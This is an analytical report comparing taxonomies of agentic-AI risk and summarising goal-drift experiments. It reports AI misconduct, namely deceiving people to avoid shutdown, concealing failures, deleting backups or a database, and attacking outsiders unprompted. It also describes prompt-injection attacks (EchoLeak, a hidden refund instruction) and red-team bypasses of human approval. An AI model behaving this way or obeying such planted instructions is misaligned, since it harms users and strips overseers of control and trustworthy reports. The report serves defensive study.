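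This explains the two entries for deception fairly well, since a model can mislead someone in a single reply and an agent can do it over a series of actions. But by the same reasoning, misalignment should also have two entries. Ghosh and colleagues list "agent LLM misalignment" among the ways safety can fail, which locates the fault in the model. The ratings are also hard to reconcile with the text, which calls deception among several agents very high impact. The table probably reflects where a company would look for each risk, and its authors probably did not work out the boundary between the two columns in detail.

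The placement could still affect what a company tests. An engineer who used only the model column to choose a new model would check for bias, leaked personal data and prompt injection, but might never compare the candidates' alignment.

### Singapore's 46 risks

Khoo and colleagues divide an agent system into three kinds of element. Components are the model, instructions, tools and memory of a single agent. Design covers how agents fit together, what access they have and how people monitor them. Capabilities are what the system can do on its own, such as running code, managing files or making payments. Khoo and colleagues prefer capabilities to a list of tools because many tools overlap in function and a single tool can have several uses.

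Their draft register assigns 46 risks to these elements. Insufficient alignment is listed under the model, and poisoned memory under memory. Cascading errors and runaway feedback loops between agents are listed under design. Deception has no entry of its own. The nearest entry, under capabilities, is an agent that delegates work to other agents to get around controls or hide responsibility.

Although the register assigns misalignment to the model, most of the controls for it apply to other parts of the system. The controls include comparing several models before deployment, requiring human approval for high-impact actions, logging the model's inputs and outputs, and setting alerts for changes in behaviour. Only the comparison can change which model the agent uses. That makes sense for organisations that rent their models and cannot retrain them.

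The surrounding system also determines how seriously a team takes the risk. In a worked example, Khoo and colleagues score a hypothetical research agent for misalignment. They give it 2 out of 5 for impact, because a person checks its reports, and 1 out of 5 for likelihood, because its task is narrow. Both scores fall below the example's thresholds of 3 and 4, so the team needs no specific controls for misalignment. The impact score is reasonable, but the likelihood score is doubtful, because a model could hide a failed search or overstate its evidence even within a narrow research task.

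### MAESTRO's seven layers

MAESTRO is a threat-modelling method that divides an agent system into seven layers:

1. The foundation model.
2. Data operations, including memory and retrieved documents.
3. Agent frameworks, which roughly correspond to the scaffold.
4. Deployment infrastructure.
5. Evaluation and observability, meaning logs, monitoring and human review.
6. Security and compliance.
7. The agent ecosystem, where agents deal with people, outside services and one another.

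The method's *Mitigation Catalog* lists controls for each layer and the threats they address. It treats "Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviour" as a single threat, so it does not separate agents that openly pursue the wrong goal from agents that conceal what they are doing. The catalog lists this threat for twelve of the controls in the seven layers: four at the model layer, one in agent frameworks, two in evaluation and five in security and compliance.

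Unlike NVIDIA's table, MAESTRO has a place for misalignment at the model layer. But the four controls there all work from outside the model, so they can leave its misaligned tendency unchanged. Engineers check the model's outputs against rules before acting on them, harden its standing instructions, watch for unusual outputs, and route critical work around the model when they suspect a problem.

The catalogue includes a control that changes the weights, rolling back to an earlier version of the model, but lists it as a defence against memory poisoning and not against misaligned behaviour. This seems backwards, because an older model would still read the poisoned note but might not have the bad tendency.

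Most of the controls for memory poisoning are in the data layer, where ten of the fourteen entries address it. The catalogue is weaker on unplanned collusion between agents, for which it offers only detection, by analysing traffic between agents at the ecosystem layer. Yet it also calls for at least one preventive control for every severe threat, so a team worried about collusion has to devise its own.

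### Adding time to the layers

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) also uses seven layers, but different ones: foundation, cognitive, memory, tool execution, coordination, ecosystem and governance. The foundation layer is the trained network, and the cognitive layer is the planning and reasoning it does on a particular task. The ecosystem layer covers software and model files from outside suppliers, and the governance layer covers logs, oversight and accountability.

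Chu then classifies each threat by the delay between its introduction and the harm:

- **Instantaneous:** the harm comes in the same call to the model.
- **Session-persistent:** it comes later in the same session.
- **Cross-session:** it comes in a later session, through stored memory.
- **Not bounded by sessions:** either behaviour drifts gradually without anyone planting anything, or a backdoor in the weights waits for its trigger.

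In one of Chu's invented cases, a customer sends a support agent a PDF receipt with a tiny hidden instruction to approve that customer's future refunds above $500. The agent stores the instruction, retrieves it six weeks later and approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000. The logs show a routine ticket in the first session and a routine refund in the second. Even an investigator who knew the problem was in memory would have to compare sessions weeks apart to find it.

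Chu places memory poisoning in the memory layer and most multi-agent failures in the coordination layer. Misalignment is spread across several layers. Reward hacking is in the cognitive layer and the drift class, and Chu records that it has no attacker. Alignment drift is in the governance layer. Deceptive alignment, in which a model appears aligned during tests and misbehaves later, is in both the cognitive and governance layers. Chu also describes sleeper agents, models with a hidden backdoor, as attacks on the foundation layer.

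Each of these placements is defensible, but each classifies the same risk by a different criterion. The trigger is in the weights, the deception affects the reasoning, and oversight fails to catch it.

| Taxonomy | Misalignment | Deception | Memory poisoning | Multi-agent failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues | System | Model and system | Memory | System |
| Khoo and colleagues | Model | No entry of its own | Memory | Mainly design |
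| *Mitigation Catalog* | Model and three other layers | Same entry as misalignment | Mainly data | Mainly ecosystem |
| Chu | Cognitive and governance | Foundation, cognitive and governance | Memory | Coordination |

The taxonomies probably agree about memory poisoning because it is physically simple. An engineer can open the memory store and delete the bad entry. Nobody can yet delete a bad tendency from a model in the same way, so researchers place misalignment wherever they expect to notice or control it.

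Chu also used the grid to look for gaps in research. Only nine of the 144 paper placements fell in the two slowest classes of the top three layers. Chu coded the papers alone and, when one was ambiguous, chose the lower layer and the faster class, which would tend to lower that count. The share stayed below 9% in a sensitivity check, so the gap is probably real, but a second coder would make the figure more convincing.

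### Where to put a defence

Sorting by component is most useful when one name covers several problems. Chu gives the example of three attacks that share the label "prompt injection" in OWASP's list of risks for language models. In the first, an attacker plants false documents in a knowledge base. In the second, a jailbreak, which is text that gets a model past its safety training, spreads from agent to agent. In the third, an attacker computes a string of characters that has the same effect on a single model. A team relying on the shared label might buy one input filter and think the problem is solved. If it sorted the attacks by component, it would see that it needs controls on documents, on messages between agents and on the model.

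Chu goes further and argues that a control reading only one layer's data cannot detect or block an attack planted only in another. The proof assumes that planting something in one layer leaves the data in the others unchanged. That assumption makes the claim true almost by definition, but it is often false in an agent. The refund attack passes through memory and ends in a $2,000 tool call, which a spending limit at the tool layer would block without reading any memory. Chu similarly observes elsewhere that an agent's tool permissions limit the harm a jailbreak can do.

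The argument supports defences at several layers, because a spending limit would not catch a poisoned note that makes the agent reveal a customer's address, but it does not show that the defence has to be in the layer where the attack began.

### Why rules for model providers describe systems

The EU AI Act places special obligations on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. They can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply, although, as the European Commission explains, the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code deals with systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers such as people losing control of a model. It groups their possible sources under three headings:

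- **Capabilities** are what a model can do, such as deceive people, plan far ahead or use tools.
- **Propensities** are what it tends to do. They include misalignment with human intent and a tendency to use its abilities harmfully, for instance to deceive.
- **Affordances** are what its surroundings let it do. The Code lists them with other contextual sources of risk, including access to tools and the level of human oversight.

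Deception appears under two headings here as well, because a model may be able to deceive but rarely do it, and a provider needs to test both the ability and the tendency. Multi-agent failure is also split between propensities, which include collusion and miscoordination, and affordances, which include access to other AI systems. Memory poisoning has no entry, although a provider could consider it as part of the software around the model.

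The chapter applies to providers of models and not to AI systems, but it tells those providers to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the system architecture and other software around the model. Recital 110 of the EU AI Act likewise says that a model's autonomy and access to tools influence systemic risk. The swap test shows why providers need to consider the surrounding system, because a provider that tests only with narrow access can badly underestimate the harm for customers who grant broad access.

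The Code therefore requires tests to match the expected use of the model, for example by using an equivalent scaffold and tools. Its glossary treats a model with access to different tools as a different version of that model, so giving the storage agent's model a delete function can create a new version even though its weights stay the same.

A provider can expect customers to let agents delete files, but it cannot know that one company keeps its only backups in a particular folder. The Code also requires providers to define risk tiers in terms of capabilities, but lets them choose whether to include propensities, so two equally capable models could be in the same tier even if one behaves much worse. The provider must still consider its test results when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

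### Where a fault starts, where it shows and where to stop it

Google's *SAIF Risk Map* identifies the components where each risk enters, where people or systems encounter it, and where an organisation can reduce it. Prompt injection starts when the model confuses instructions with data. It appears in the model and in the software that handles the model's input. Google recommends training the model and filtering inputs and outputs.

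The three answers are more informative than a single location, but they can still be wrong. According to the map, unintended actions by an agent enter the system when someone connects agents or plugins to it. *Focus on Agents*, Google's companion guide, says the accidental ones are "sometimes known as misalignment" and lists only those who use a model, not those who create it, as able to mitigate them. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's simulated exercises, in which the rate of attempted attacks varied widely between models, so some developers had evidently done something that reduced the risk.

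The three locations can be far apart, as the storage agent shows. Suppose it deletes the company's only backups, and nobody notices until an employee tries to restore a file. The loss appears in the storage service, but its cause could be in at least four places. The table gives invented rates for each.

| Where it starts | What goes wrong | Backups lost per 10,000 jobs | Lasting repair |
|---|---|---|---|
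| Model | It tends to treat unopened files as waste | 6 | The developer retrains it |
| Memory | A note about old video drafts says that anything unopened for 90 days can go | 2 | Someone corrects the note |
| Tool | The file listing omits the label "backup" | 1 | An engineer fixes the listing |
| Another agent | It passes on the goal but leaves out the manager's exceptions | 1 | An engineer changes the handover |

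The model is the most common source, so an engineer sorting by origin would start there. Even a perfect repair to the model would leave four losses in every 10,000 jobs. Now suppose the company sets the storage service to refuse any deletion by the agent in the backup folder, and this works 95% of the time because a few backups are stored elsewhere. Only half a loss per 10,000 jobs remains:

10 × 0.05 = 0.5

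The storage service is the best place for this company's defence because the four paths meet there, although none of the losses started in it. Ghosh and colleagues note that engineers can check a tool call in the layer that makes the call, in the tool itself, or in both. A check in the storage agent's scaffold would protect the backups from that agent, but a check in the storage service itself could also protect them from any agent the company adds later.

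The rule has two weaknesses that retraining does not share. It protects only marked folders, so the model's judgement is the last protection for a valuable folder that nobody marked. It also does not protect the developer's other customers.

In Singapore's register, the same deletion could match at least five entries: insufficient alignment, vague instructions, overly broad permissions, plans that overlook safety, and unintended deletion of files. These fall under all three kinds of element. The overlap helps a team designing the agent, because each entry comes with different controls, but it complicates counting incidents by component, since one deletion could appear in the totals five times.

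One of the register's basic controls for unintended deletion is soft delete, which keeps deleted files recoverable for a while. It would work whichever component was at fault, provided the company let the agent's account delete files but not purge them. Otherwise, an agent told to cut the storage bill may well find and purge the soft-deleted files too, since they usually still take up paid storage.

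## Sorting by what the agent does: goal hijack, misuse of tools and rogue agents

When an agent deletes a company's backups, investigators can see what it did long before they know why or which component was at fault. Several organisations therefore name risks after what the agent does, such as hijacked goals or misused tools, and use real incidents and attack exercises to decide which risks to list. The names are easy to remember, but people disagree about what some of them mean. Some writers call an agent "rogue" only if an attacker has compromised it, while others include agents that nobody attacked.

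### OWASP's seventeen threats

Version 1.1 of OWASP's threat guide, from December 2025, contains seventeen numbered threats. Three of them cover agents that pursue the wrong ends.

| Threat | What happens | Attacker needed? |
|---|---|---|
| T6, goal manipulation | Hostile text, data or tools change what the agent plans to do | Yes |
| T7, misaligned and deceptive behaviours | The agent misreads its goal, or deceives people to reach it | The guide is inconsistent |
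| T13, rogue agents in multi-agent systems | A malicious or compromised agent exploits the trust of other agents | Yes |

In its summary of T7, OWASP describes agents that develop misaligned strategies "without direct malicious input". The longer description begins with attackers who exploit prompt injection, which T6 already covers. The summary fits OWASP's examples better, because none of the five involves an attacker. In one, a trading agent ignores regulations to meet a profit target. In another, an agent claims to have poor eyesight to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots.

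At least one of the five examples is not an observed failure. OWASP includes the story of a drone in a military simulation that "reportedly" treated its operator's abort command as an obstacle. The US Air Force officer who told that story in 2023 later said it was a thought experiment and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation.

Readers of the guide find threats by answering six questions about their system. The first is whether the agent works out its own steps, and a yes directs them to the threats of goal manipulation and misaligned behaviour. Rogue agents appear only under the sixth question, which is whether several agents interact. A company with a single storage agent would answer no and never reach them, so it needs the separate entry for misalignment.

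Recommended defences against misaligned behaviour include training the model, whereas for rogue agents OWASP suggests limiting their autonomy, hosting them in a controlled environment and monitoring them continuously.

### Ten entries and six incidents

On 9 December 2025, OWASP released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, numbered ASI01 to ASI10. The launch post by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, presents the entries as a response to real incidents. It names an incident for each of six entries, but none for identity and privilege abuse, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures or the exploitation of human trust.

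The incident for ASI01, goal hijack, is EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes a variant in which an attacker sends an email containing a hidden instruction. When an employee later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, it collects earlier emails and their attachments and sends them outside the company, without the employee having to click on anything.

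OWASP sometimes classifies the same incident in different ways. Its threat guide lists an attack on Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, under supply chain compromise, while its launch post uses the attack as an example of tool misuse. The attacker had slipped an instruction to wipe users' systems into the assistant's code, and Amazon unknowingly published it to thousands of developers. Both classifications are reasonable, because the instruction arrived through the supply chain and would have done its damage through the assistant's tools had it run as intended. Similarly, the guide lists a coding agent's deletion of a database at Replit under supply chain compromise, and the post lists it under rogue agents.

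The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises OWASP's two top-ten lists as narrow, short on detail about how attacks appear in practice, and hard to translate into controls. Cisco was promoting its own framework, but a list of ten entries inevitably leaves things out. OWASP has since partly addressed the complaint about controls with *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, a guide for builders and defenders that it published in November 2026.

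### Where goal hijack ends and going rogue begins

The newsletter Resilient Cyber, whose author sat on OWASP's review board, quotes the Top 10's definitions. Goal hijack involves attackers "manipulating an agent's objectives, task selection, or decision pathways". Rogue agents are "malicious or compromised AI agents that deviate from their intended function or authorized scope".

Read literally, the second definition excludes the storage agent, which nobody had compromised, unless "malicious" can describe a model's own aims. But the project's leaders seem to intend a wider definition. In the launch post, Sotiropoulos and colleagues summarise ASI10 as "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action", and one of Sotiropoulos's slides describes an agent that becomes "misaligned or compromised". *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), a review of security frameworks, shortens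 the entry to "rogue agent misalignment", which leaves out compromised agents.

ASI10 covers rogue behaviour whether or not an attacker caused it. The security vendor PointGuard AI writes in *OWASP ASI10* that prompt injection or a tampered component can set an agent off course, and that rogue behaviour is "defined by how the agent acts afterward". PointGuard AI includes cases where the agent keeps misbehaving after someone has removed the hostile material. On this account, ASI01 covers an attacker taking control of the agent's goal, while ASI10 covers what the agent goes on to do, whatever the original cause.

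In practice, it can be hard to tell a goal hijack from a rogue agent. Suppose an invoice contains hidden instructions to use a new bank account, and the payment agent obeys. This is a goal hijack. The staff delete the invoice, but a week later the agent sends another payment to the same account, so it now seems to be rogue.

The agent most likely saved the account number to memory. OWASP covers that under a different entry, ASI06, which Sotiropoulos illustrates with an assistant that keeps following an attacker's text weeks later. The staff can clear the memory and run the job again. If the payments to the new account stop, the problem was memory poisoning. If they continue, the staff should check whether the attacker changed something else, such as the standing instructions or a tool.

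If all of those are clean too, the remaining possible source is the model itself. Most agents' weights do not change while they work, so reading the invoice cannot have given the model a new tendency. Either the model was inclined to do this before the attack, or the staff have missed something. For these agents, "an attack turned it rogue" is therefore rarely a complete diagnosis. It describes a stage of the incident, and the investigator still has to find where the bad instruction or tendency is now.

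### Counting rogue agents

The breadth of ASI10 also makes it a poor measure of how often models misbehave on their own. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) assigns one or more OWASP codes to each of 451 records. Its rule for ASI10 covers harmful or deceptive conduct outside an agent's intended function or authorised scope, "including adversary-operated agent use". A criminal's agent that does exactly what the criminal wants can therefore have the same code as a company's agent that deceives its owner. The registry rightly presents the codes as a search index, not as an estimate of real-world risk.

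Separate entries would make counting easier. The taxonomy in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) defines goal hijacking as the work of an adversary and has a separate entry for "strategic and deceptive misalignment". The second entry can also involve attackers, because it includes sleeper behaviour, which can come from a planted backdoor.

### The deleted backups as tool misuse

PointGuard AI, like Aikido, puts agents that delete backups to save money under ASI10. But ASI02, tool misuse and exploitation, fits these agents better. In the definition Resilient Cyber quotes, the agent stays within its privileges but "applies a legitimate tool in an unsafe or unintended way". OWASP's first example is deleting valuable data. ASI02 is also broader than the tool misuse category in the threat guide, which requires an attacker.

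The storage agent had permission to delete files and was doing the job the manager gave it. Whether it left its intended function depends on how the backups were meant to be handled, which nobody had written down.

A company that treated the case only as a rogue agent might lose its backups even with excellent monitoring, because OWASP recommends different controls for tool misuse and rogue agents. For tool misuse, it recommends approval of individual actions, sandboxes and "least agency", which extends least privilege to how much an agent may decide for itself. For rogue agents, it focuses on governance, logging, isolation, monitoring and rapid containment. Approval comes before a deletion, whereas monitoring usually raises an alarm once the deletion has begun.

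The entries also divide deception by who takes the final step. Suppose the agent falsely reports that it has checked the backups. If the manager believes the report and deletes the originals, the case belongs under ASI09, human-agent trust exploitation, because a person did the damage. If the agent deletes the originals itself, ASI10 fits better. The developer would need to correct the same tendency in both cases.

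### Excessive agency moves from sixth to third

OWASP also maintains an older list for applications built on language models, and published the 2026 edition in August. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, access or freedom to act than is safe, rose from sixth place to third. Improper output handling, which means using a model's output without checking it first, fell from fifth to tenth.

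Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems*, reports that this was the first edition to use recorded incidents. The 6,639 incidents counted for a quarter of the ranking, and practitioner consensus counted for the rest. Steve Wilson, who co-led the project, argues that the hardest problems now sit outside the model. He recommends read-only tools where possible, requests that carry the user's own limited permissions, a checkpoint between the model and other systems, and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. Constantin notes that Wilson also works for a security company.

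The new ranking suggests that practitioners worry more about what agents can access. It is weaker evidence that models have become a smaller part of the problem, because three-quarters of the ranking's weight is opinion, and practitioners who deploy rented models naturally think about the permissions they control. Almost any serious agent incident could also count as excessive agency, since the agent needed enough access to do the damage. In the invented figures for the swap test, broad access accounted for very little harm with one model and a great deal with the other. A ranking that counted every loss under broad access as excessive agency would hide that difference.

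### Rogue agents in the six agencies' guidance

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies, groups risks under headings that include privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, and structural risks. It puts goal misalignment and deception under behaviour. Its examples of deception include an agent that misrepresents its actions to avoid a shutdown and one that conceals the vulnerabilities it finds.

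Behaviour risks include attacks on the agent as well as the model's own tendencies. The agencies define them as ways in which agents may act unexpectedly, cause harm or become exploitable, so the heading covers prompt injection, jailbreaks and poisoned training data. It also covers attackers who take over an agent and misuse its legitimate access, as a dishonest employee would.

The agencies place rogue agents under structural risks. They describe how "a single compromised agent" can spread false information through a group of agents, exploit their trust in one another or work through hidden channels. They list ways an attacker could cause this, including stealing credentials, tampering with the supply chain and altering the model. Their description is close to T13 in OWASP's threat guide but much narrower than ASI10.

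The same agent could therefore be rogue under one framework and not under another. If the storage agent deletes the backups without an attacker's involvement, PointGuard AI would call it rogue, but the agencies would classify it as goal misalignment. The table shows how five sources use the term, including an article by the security company Trend Micro that distinguishes accidental from malicious rogues.

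| Source | Agents that count as rogue | Attacker needed? |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's threat guide | Malicious or compromised agents in a group | Yes |
| Sotiropoulos on ASI10 | Misaligned or compromised agents | No |
| *The Agent Incident Registry* | Agents that do harm outside their function or scope, including those an adversary operates | No |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Compromised agents in a group | Yes |
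| Trend Micro | Agents that go wrong by accident, and agents that someone built to attack | No |

News coverage adds to the confusion. In October, a trade headline applied "rogue AI agents" to the incident practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, which do not count anything an attacker instructed as a control incident. But in the six agencies' guidance, which NSA and CISA had helped write, a rogue agent is one that an attacker has compromised. A reader who knew the term from the headline could take it to mean the opposite of its meaning in the guidance.

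This could matter in a contract. Suppose a hospital requires its software supplier to report any "rogue agent" within a day, and the supplier's agent deletes appointment records because it takes them for duplicates. Under the agencies' definition, the supplier could argue that it had nothing to report because nobody had compromised the agent. The hospital would do better to require a report of any significant action outside the agent's instructions or permissions, whatever the suspected cause. The supplier could later classify the incident as "compromised", "misaligned" or "cause unknown".

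The word "compromised" can be ambiguous. An agent that obeys a hidden instruction in an email still has its original weights, software and passwords, and it may behave well on its next job. Some people would call it compromised, while others would say that an attacker only misled it.

### Microsoft's seven additions

Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy divides failures in two ways. The first separates novel failures, which are unique to agents, from existing failures, which were already known but become more serious in agents. An attacker manipulating the flow of work between agents is a novel failure, and memory poisoning is an existing one. The second separates security failures, which damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, from safety failures, which harm users or society in other ways. Neither division depends on whether the model or the surrounding system is at fault.

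In June 2026, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* added seven categories, based on a year of work by its red team, a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

| New category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | An outside component carries instructions that change the agent's behaviour |
| Goal hijacking | Hostile instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent |
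| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims an identity or permissions it doesn't have |
| Visual attack on computer-use agents | Something on the screen instructs the agent without looking suspicious to a person |
| Session context contamination | Material planted early in a session biases later steps |
| MCP and plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the trust built into the connections to tools |
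| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals internal details that help an attacker |

The supply chain category shows why the revision was necessary. In conventional software, a tampered component usually contains malicious code, which a scanner can look for. But a plain sentence in a tool's description can be enough to make an agent misbehave. Microsoft reports that researchers found 336 malicious plugins in the marketplace for OpenClaw, the personal agent that Summer Yue used.

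Microsoft separates goal hijacking from the compromise of an agent, because an attacker can change the agent's goal "without fully compromising the underlying agent". Under this distinction, the misled email assistant would be hijacked but not necessarily compromised. Microsoft's definition of goal hijacking requires adversarial instructions, so it doesn't cover an agent that adopts a bad goal on its own.

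### Human approval under attack

The red team defeated human approval more consistently than any other safeguard. In some exercises, people became so used to requests that they approved them without much thought. In others, the system did not ask for approval every time it should have, or a series of small steps added up to something a person would have stopped. Some attacks needed no human action after the user started the agent.

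These findings come from deployed systems, so they are more informative than a thought experiment. But Microsoft's summary describes bypasses at "very high frequency" without giving the number of exercises or a success rate. Red teams also repeat methods that work, so the frequency partly reflects their choices. The findings are a good reason not to rely on approval alone, but a company can't use them to estimate how often its own approval step would fail.

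Microsoft's suggested fixes would also help when there is no attacker. One is to have ordinary software, rather than a model, decide when approval is necessary. Another is to write the approval request from the actual tool calls instead of the agent's description of them. The storage agent might describe its plan as "removing unused files", but a request based on the tool calls would show that it was about to delete everything in the backup folder. Microsoft also recommends stricter approval for actions that are harder to reverse, so the manager could skip the temporary files and concentrate on the backups.

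### What tests of the model alone can miss

According to Microsoft, "model-level evaluation alone" will not reveal three of the problems its red team found: approval bypasses that need no click, trust escalation between agents, and contamination that builds up over a session.

The argument is strongest for trust escalation. Suppose one agent sends a coordinating agent a message claiming administrator rights. A tester can check whether the coordinator's model accepts the claim, but whether the first agent gains any access depends on whether the software verifies identities. Questioning the model can't reveal that, or whether the scaffold sometimes skips an approval step.

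Session contamination is less clear-cut. Testers can give a model a long invented history and see how it affects the next action, as AISI did when it replayed the attack on the software maintainer. That replay still counts as a test of the model because a simulator replaced every tool. Such a test can show how easily earlier material influences the model, but not what a particular company's scaffold keeps, summarises or throws away.

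### Could attack exercises reveal misalignment?

None of Microsoft's seven additions describes an agent that develops harmful aims of its own. Six involve hostile material or a compromised component, and the seventh, disclosure, matters mainly because an attacker can use what the agent reveals. The absence of misalignment is weak evidence that it is rare. A year of attack exercises could reveal misalignment, but mostly by accident, because red teamers play the attacker. If an agent misbehaves during an exercise, their own attack is the obvious explanation, and they have little reason to look for another.

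The exercises would be more informative if the red team also ran each job without the attack. Suppose an agent leaks a contract in 30 of 100 runs when the team hides an instruction in a document, and in 5 of 100 runs when it doesn't. The attack probably explains about 25 of the 30 leaks. The other five suggest a problem that already existed in the model or the system around it, which the team could investigate with a swap test.

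Rare tendencies need many more clean runs. If an agent does something seriously wrong in one ordinary job out of every 1,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in 100 jobs is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

That chance is less than one in ten. To have a 95% chance, the team would need about 3,000 jobs, and a person or program would have to check the results of each one. This is a poor use of skilled attackers' time, and automated tests with simulated tools would be cheaper.

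The kind of job agents are given matters as well as the number of jobs. In Microsoft's exercises the agent was the target, whereas in the July incidents at AISI and OpenAI, agents working on long tasks that sometimes had no permitted solution attacked outsiders without being told to. A red team that wants to find this behaviour should spend part of its time giving agents difficult, ordinary work and not intervening.

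## Why irreversible harm can come before drift is detected

Testing an agent on many ordinary jobs before release can reveal a rare tendency, but the agent's behaviour may also change after release. This change is called drift, and companies monitor working agents to detect it. A monitor usually has to record several harmful acts before it can distinguish drift from chance, and one of those acts may be irreversible.

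### Four meanings of "drift"

People use the word for at least four different things, and each needs a different check.

| What changes | Example with the storage agent | How an engineer could check |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The provider replaces the rented model with an updated one | Compare the version in use with the version tested |
| Memory or context | A note saved last month says that unopened files can go | Read the stored notes and the full prompt |
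| The surroundings, while the agent behaves as before | A new backup program gives its files names that look temporary, and the agent deletes temporary files as usual | Compare files, tools and permissions with those at launch |
| How closely the agent keeps to its goal in a long task | Told to spare client files, it starts deleting them in the sixth hour | Compare its actions with its instructions |

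The last row describes a result, often caused by one of the others. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) divides it further. In "commitment drift", the goal is missing from the text the model receives. In "binding drift", the goal is still there, but the model no longer connects it with what it refers to. For example, the text may still include a rule to spare client files, but the agent no longer connects that rule with the right folder. Repeating the goal should fix commitment drift but may not fix binding drift.

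*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that agents have to adapt their subgoals to circumstances, which makes legitimate adaptation hard to distinguish from drift, and that testers still lack an agreed criterion for goal drift.

### Experiments on goal drift

In the early experiments in *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), an agent managed an invented firm's investments and was given a goal, such as minimising the emissions of the companies the firm owned. In some runs, the agent received news articles and emails that pressed it to prioritise profit instead but never ordered it to. In others, it had to pursue profit for a while and then return to its main goal.

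The drift score compared each run with an undisturbed one. If the agent put 80% of its budget into suitable stocks when left alone and 60% under pressure, the score was 0.2. A second score covered inaction, such as failing to sell unsuitable stocks after the switch back.

All four models drifted to some degree. When the instructions simply stated a profit goal, drift scores under pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and more forceful instructions lowered them considerably. In the runs that switched goals, GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs. Drift scores were consistently higher for inaction than for action.

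Arike and colleagues tested what causes the drift by replacing the profit-seeking phase with one meaningless message of the same length, and the agents drifted much less. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, drift increased as the history grew. This suggests that drift comes more from agents copying the pattern of their own past behaviour than from their distance from the instructions. They call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

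These models are now old, and newer ones did much better in the same simulation. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) found essentially zero drift over 30 steps in every model tested except GPT-4o mini. The researchers then gave the newer models the history of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, to continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting, and only GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 consistently recovered. In a harder version, with a 32-step phase devoted to a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered. Many of the others recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the unsuitable stocks they had inherited.

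A company could easily recreate this situation by upgrading the model in the middle of a long job. The new model might pass every test from a clean start and still continue the old model's mistakes. It is hard to say how often that would happen, because the inherited history came from a single run, and most models recovered well in a second simulation, set in an emergency room.

In the emergency room, the agent had instructions to put insured patients first, while messages and deaths in the queue pressed it to treat the sickest first. An agent that treated the sickest first received a higher drift score, although many people would prefer that choice. Drift scores measure departure from an assigned goal, and that departure isn't always harmful.

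*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in coding agents. GPT-5 mini was told to save time by reusing an earlier login check, while comments in the code gave reasons to check again. It followed the instruction at first, but by the ninth of twelve tasks it was disobeying in all ten runs, which made the code more secure. Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes drifted the other way, exporting personal data without anonymising it when the comments contained complaints about lost accuracy.

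More recent models seem to keep their main goal even when the scaffold summarises their history several times. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) had agents build browser games in runs of around a thousand model calls. On large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's adherence to its original plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter of the run, but its work served the assigned goal throughout. Most of the unplanned work came from features approved after the agent had written the plan. Kimi K3 kept to its goal 96.1% of the time, or 99.3% if violations of process rules don't count. A monitor that treated every departure from the plan as drift would therefore raise many false alarms with these models, and one that checked only the final goal would miss violations of process rules.

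### The same weights, different behaviour

Checking a model's weights cannot rule out drift, because changes in the text the model receives can also affect its behaviour. In one of Chen's tests, GLM-5.1 broke an organisation's rule in 60% of trials when working from a summary that omitted the rule. Adding the rule back to the same summary reduced violations to zero.

The effect of summarising the history also depended on where the rule was in the prompt. Summarising caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, which the scaffold preserved. Summarising raised violations by 50 percentage points when the rule came from the user and by 45 when it came from memory. An engineer could cause this kind of drift by moving a company's rules from one file to another.

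Even when an agent's instructions stay the same, a change in its surroundings can make them wrong. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows this with a simulated organism that steers towards food using a controller with only twenty parameters. Shkolnikov froze the controller and then swapped the meaning of its left and right food sensors. The controller kept applying its old rule and steered the organism away from the food. This is a toy simulation with no language model, but the storage agent could fail in the same way if a new backup program started using file names that the agent had learned to treat as rubbish.

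### How many harmful acts come before the alarm

Suppose the storage agent does something harmful in 1 of every 1,000 actions, and then a change raises the rate to 3 in 1,000. Even if the company's monitor recognises every harmful act at once, the company can't treat a single one as proof of drift, because harmful acts also happened before the change.

A running statistical test handles this by keeping a score. A harmful act is three times as likely at the new rate as at the old one, so each one adds the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, to the score. A harmless act is very slightly more likely at the old rate, so each one subtracts about 0.002. The score never falls below zero, which stops a long good record from hiding a later change. After the change, the average gain per action is:

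(0.003 × 1.0986) − (0.997 × 0.0020) ≈ 0.0013

Statisticians call this the information per action. It is small because nearly all actions are harmless at either rate.

The company wants no more than one false alarm per 10,000 actions on average. A standard rule that guarantees this is to raise the alarm when the score reaches ln(10,000), or about 9.2. The usual approximation for the delay is that threshold divided by the information per action:

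ln(10,000) ÷ 0.0013 ≈ 7,100 actions

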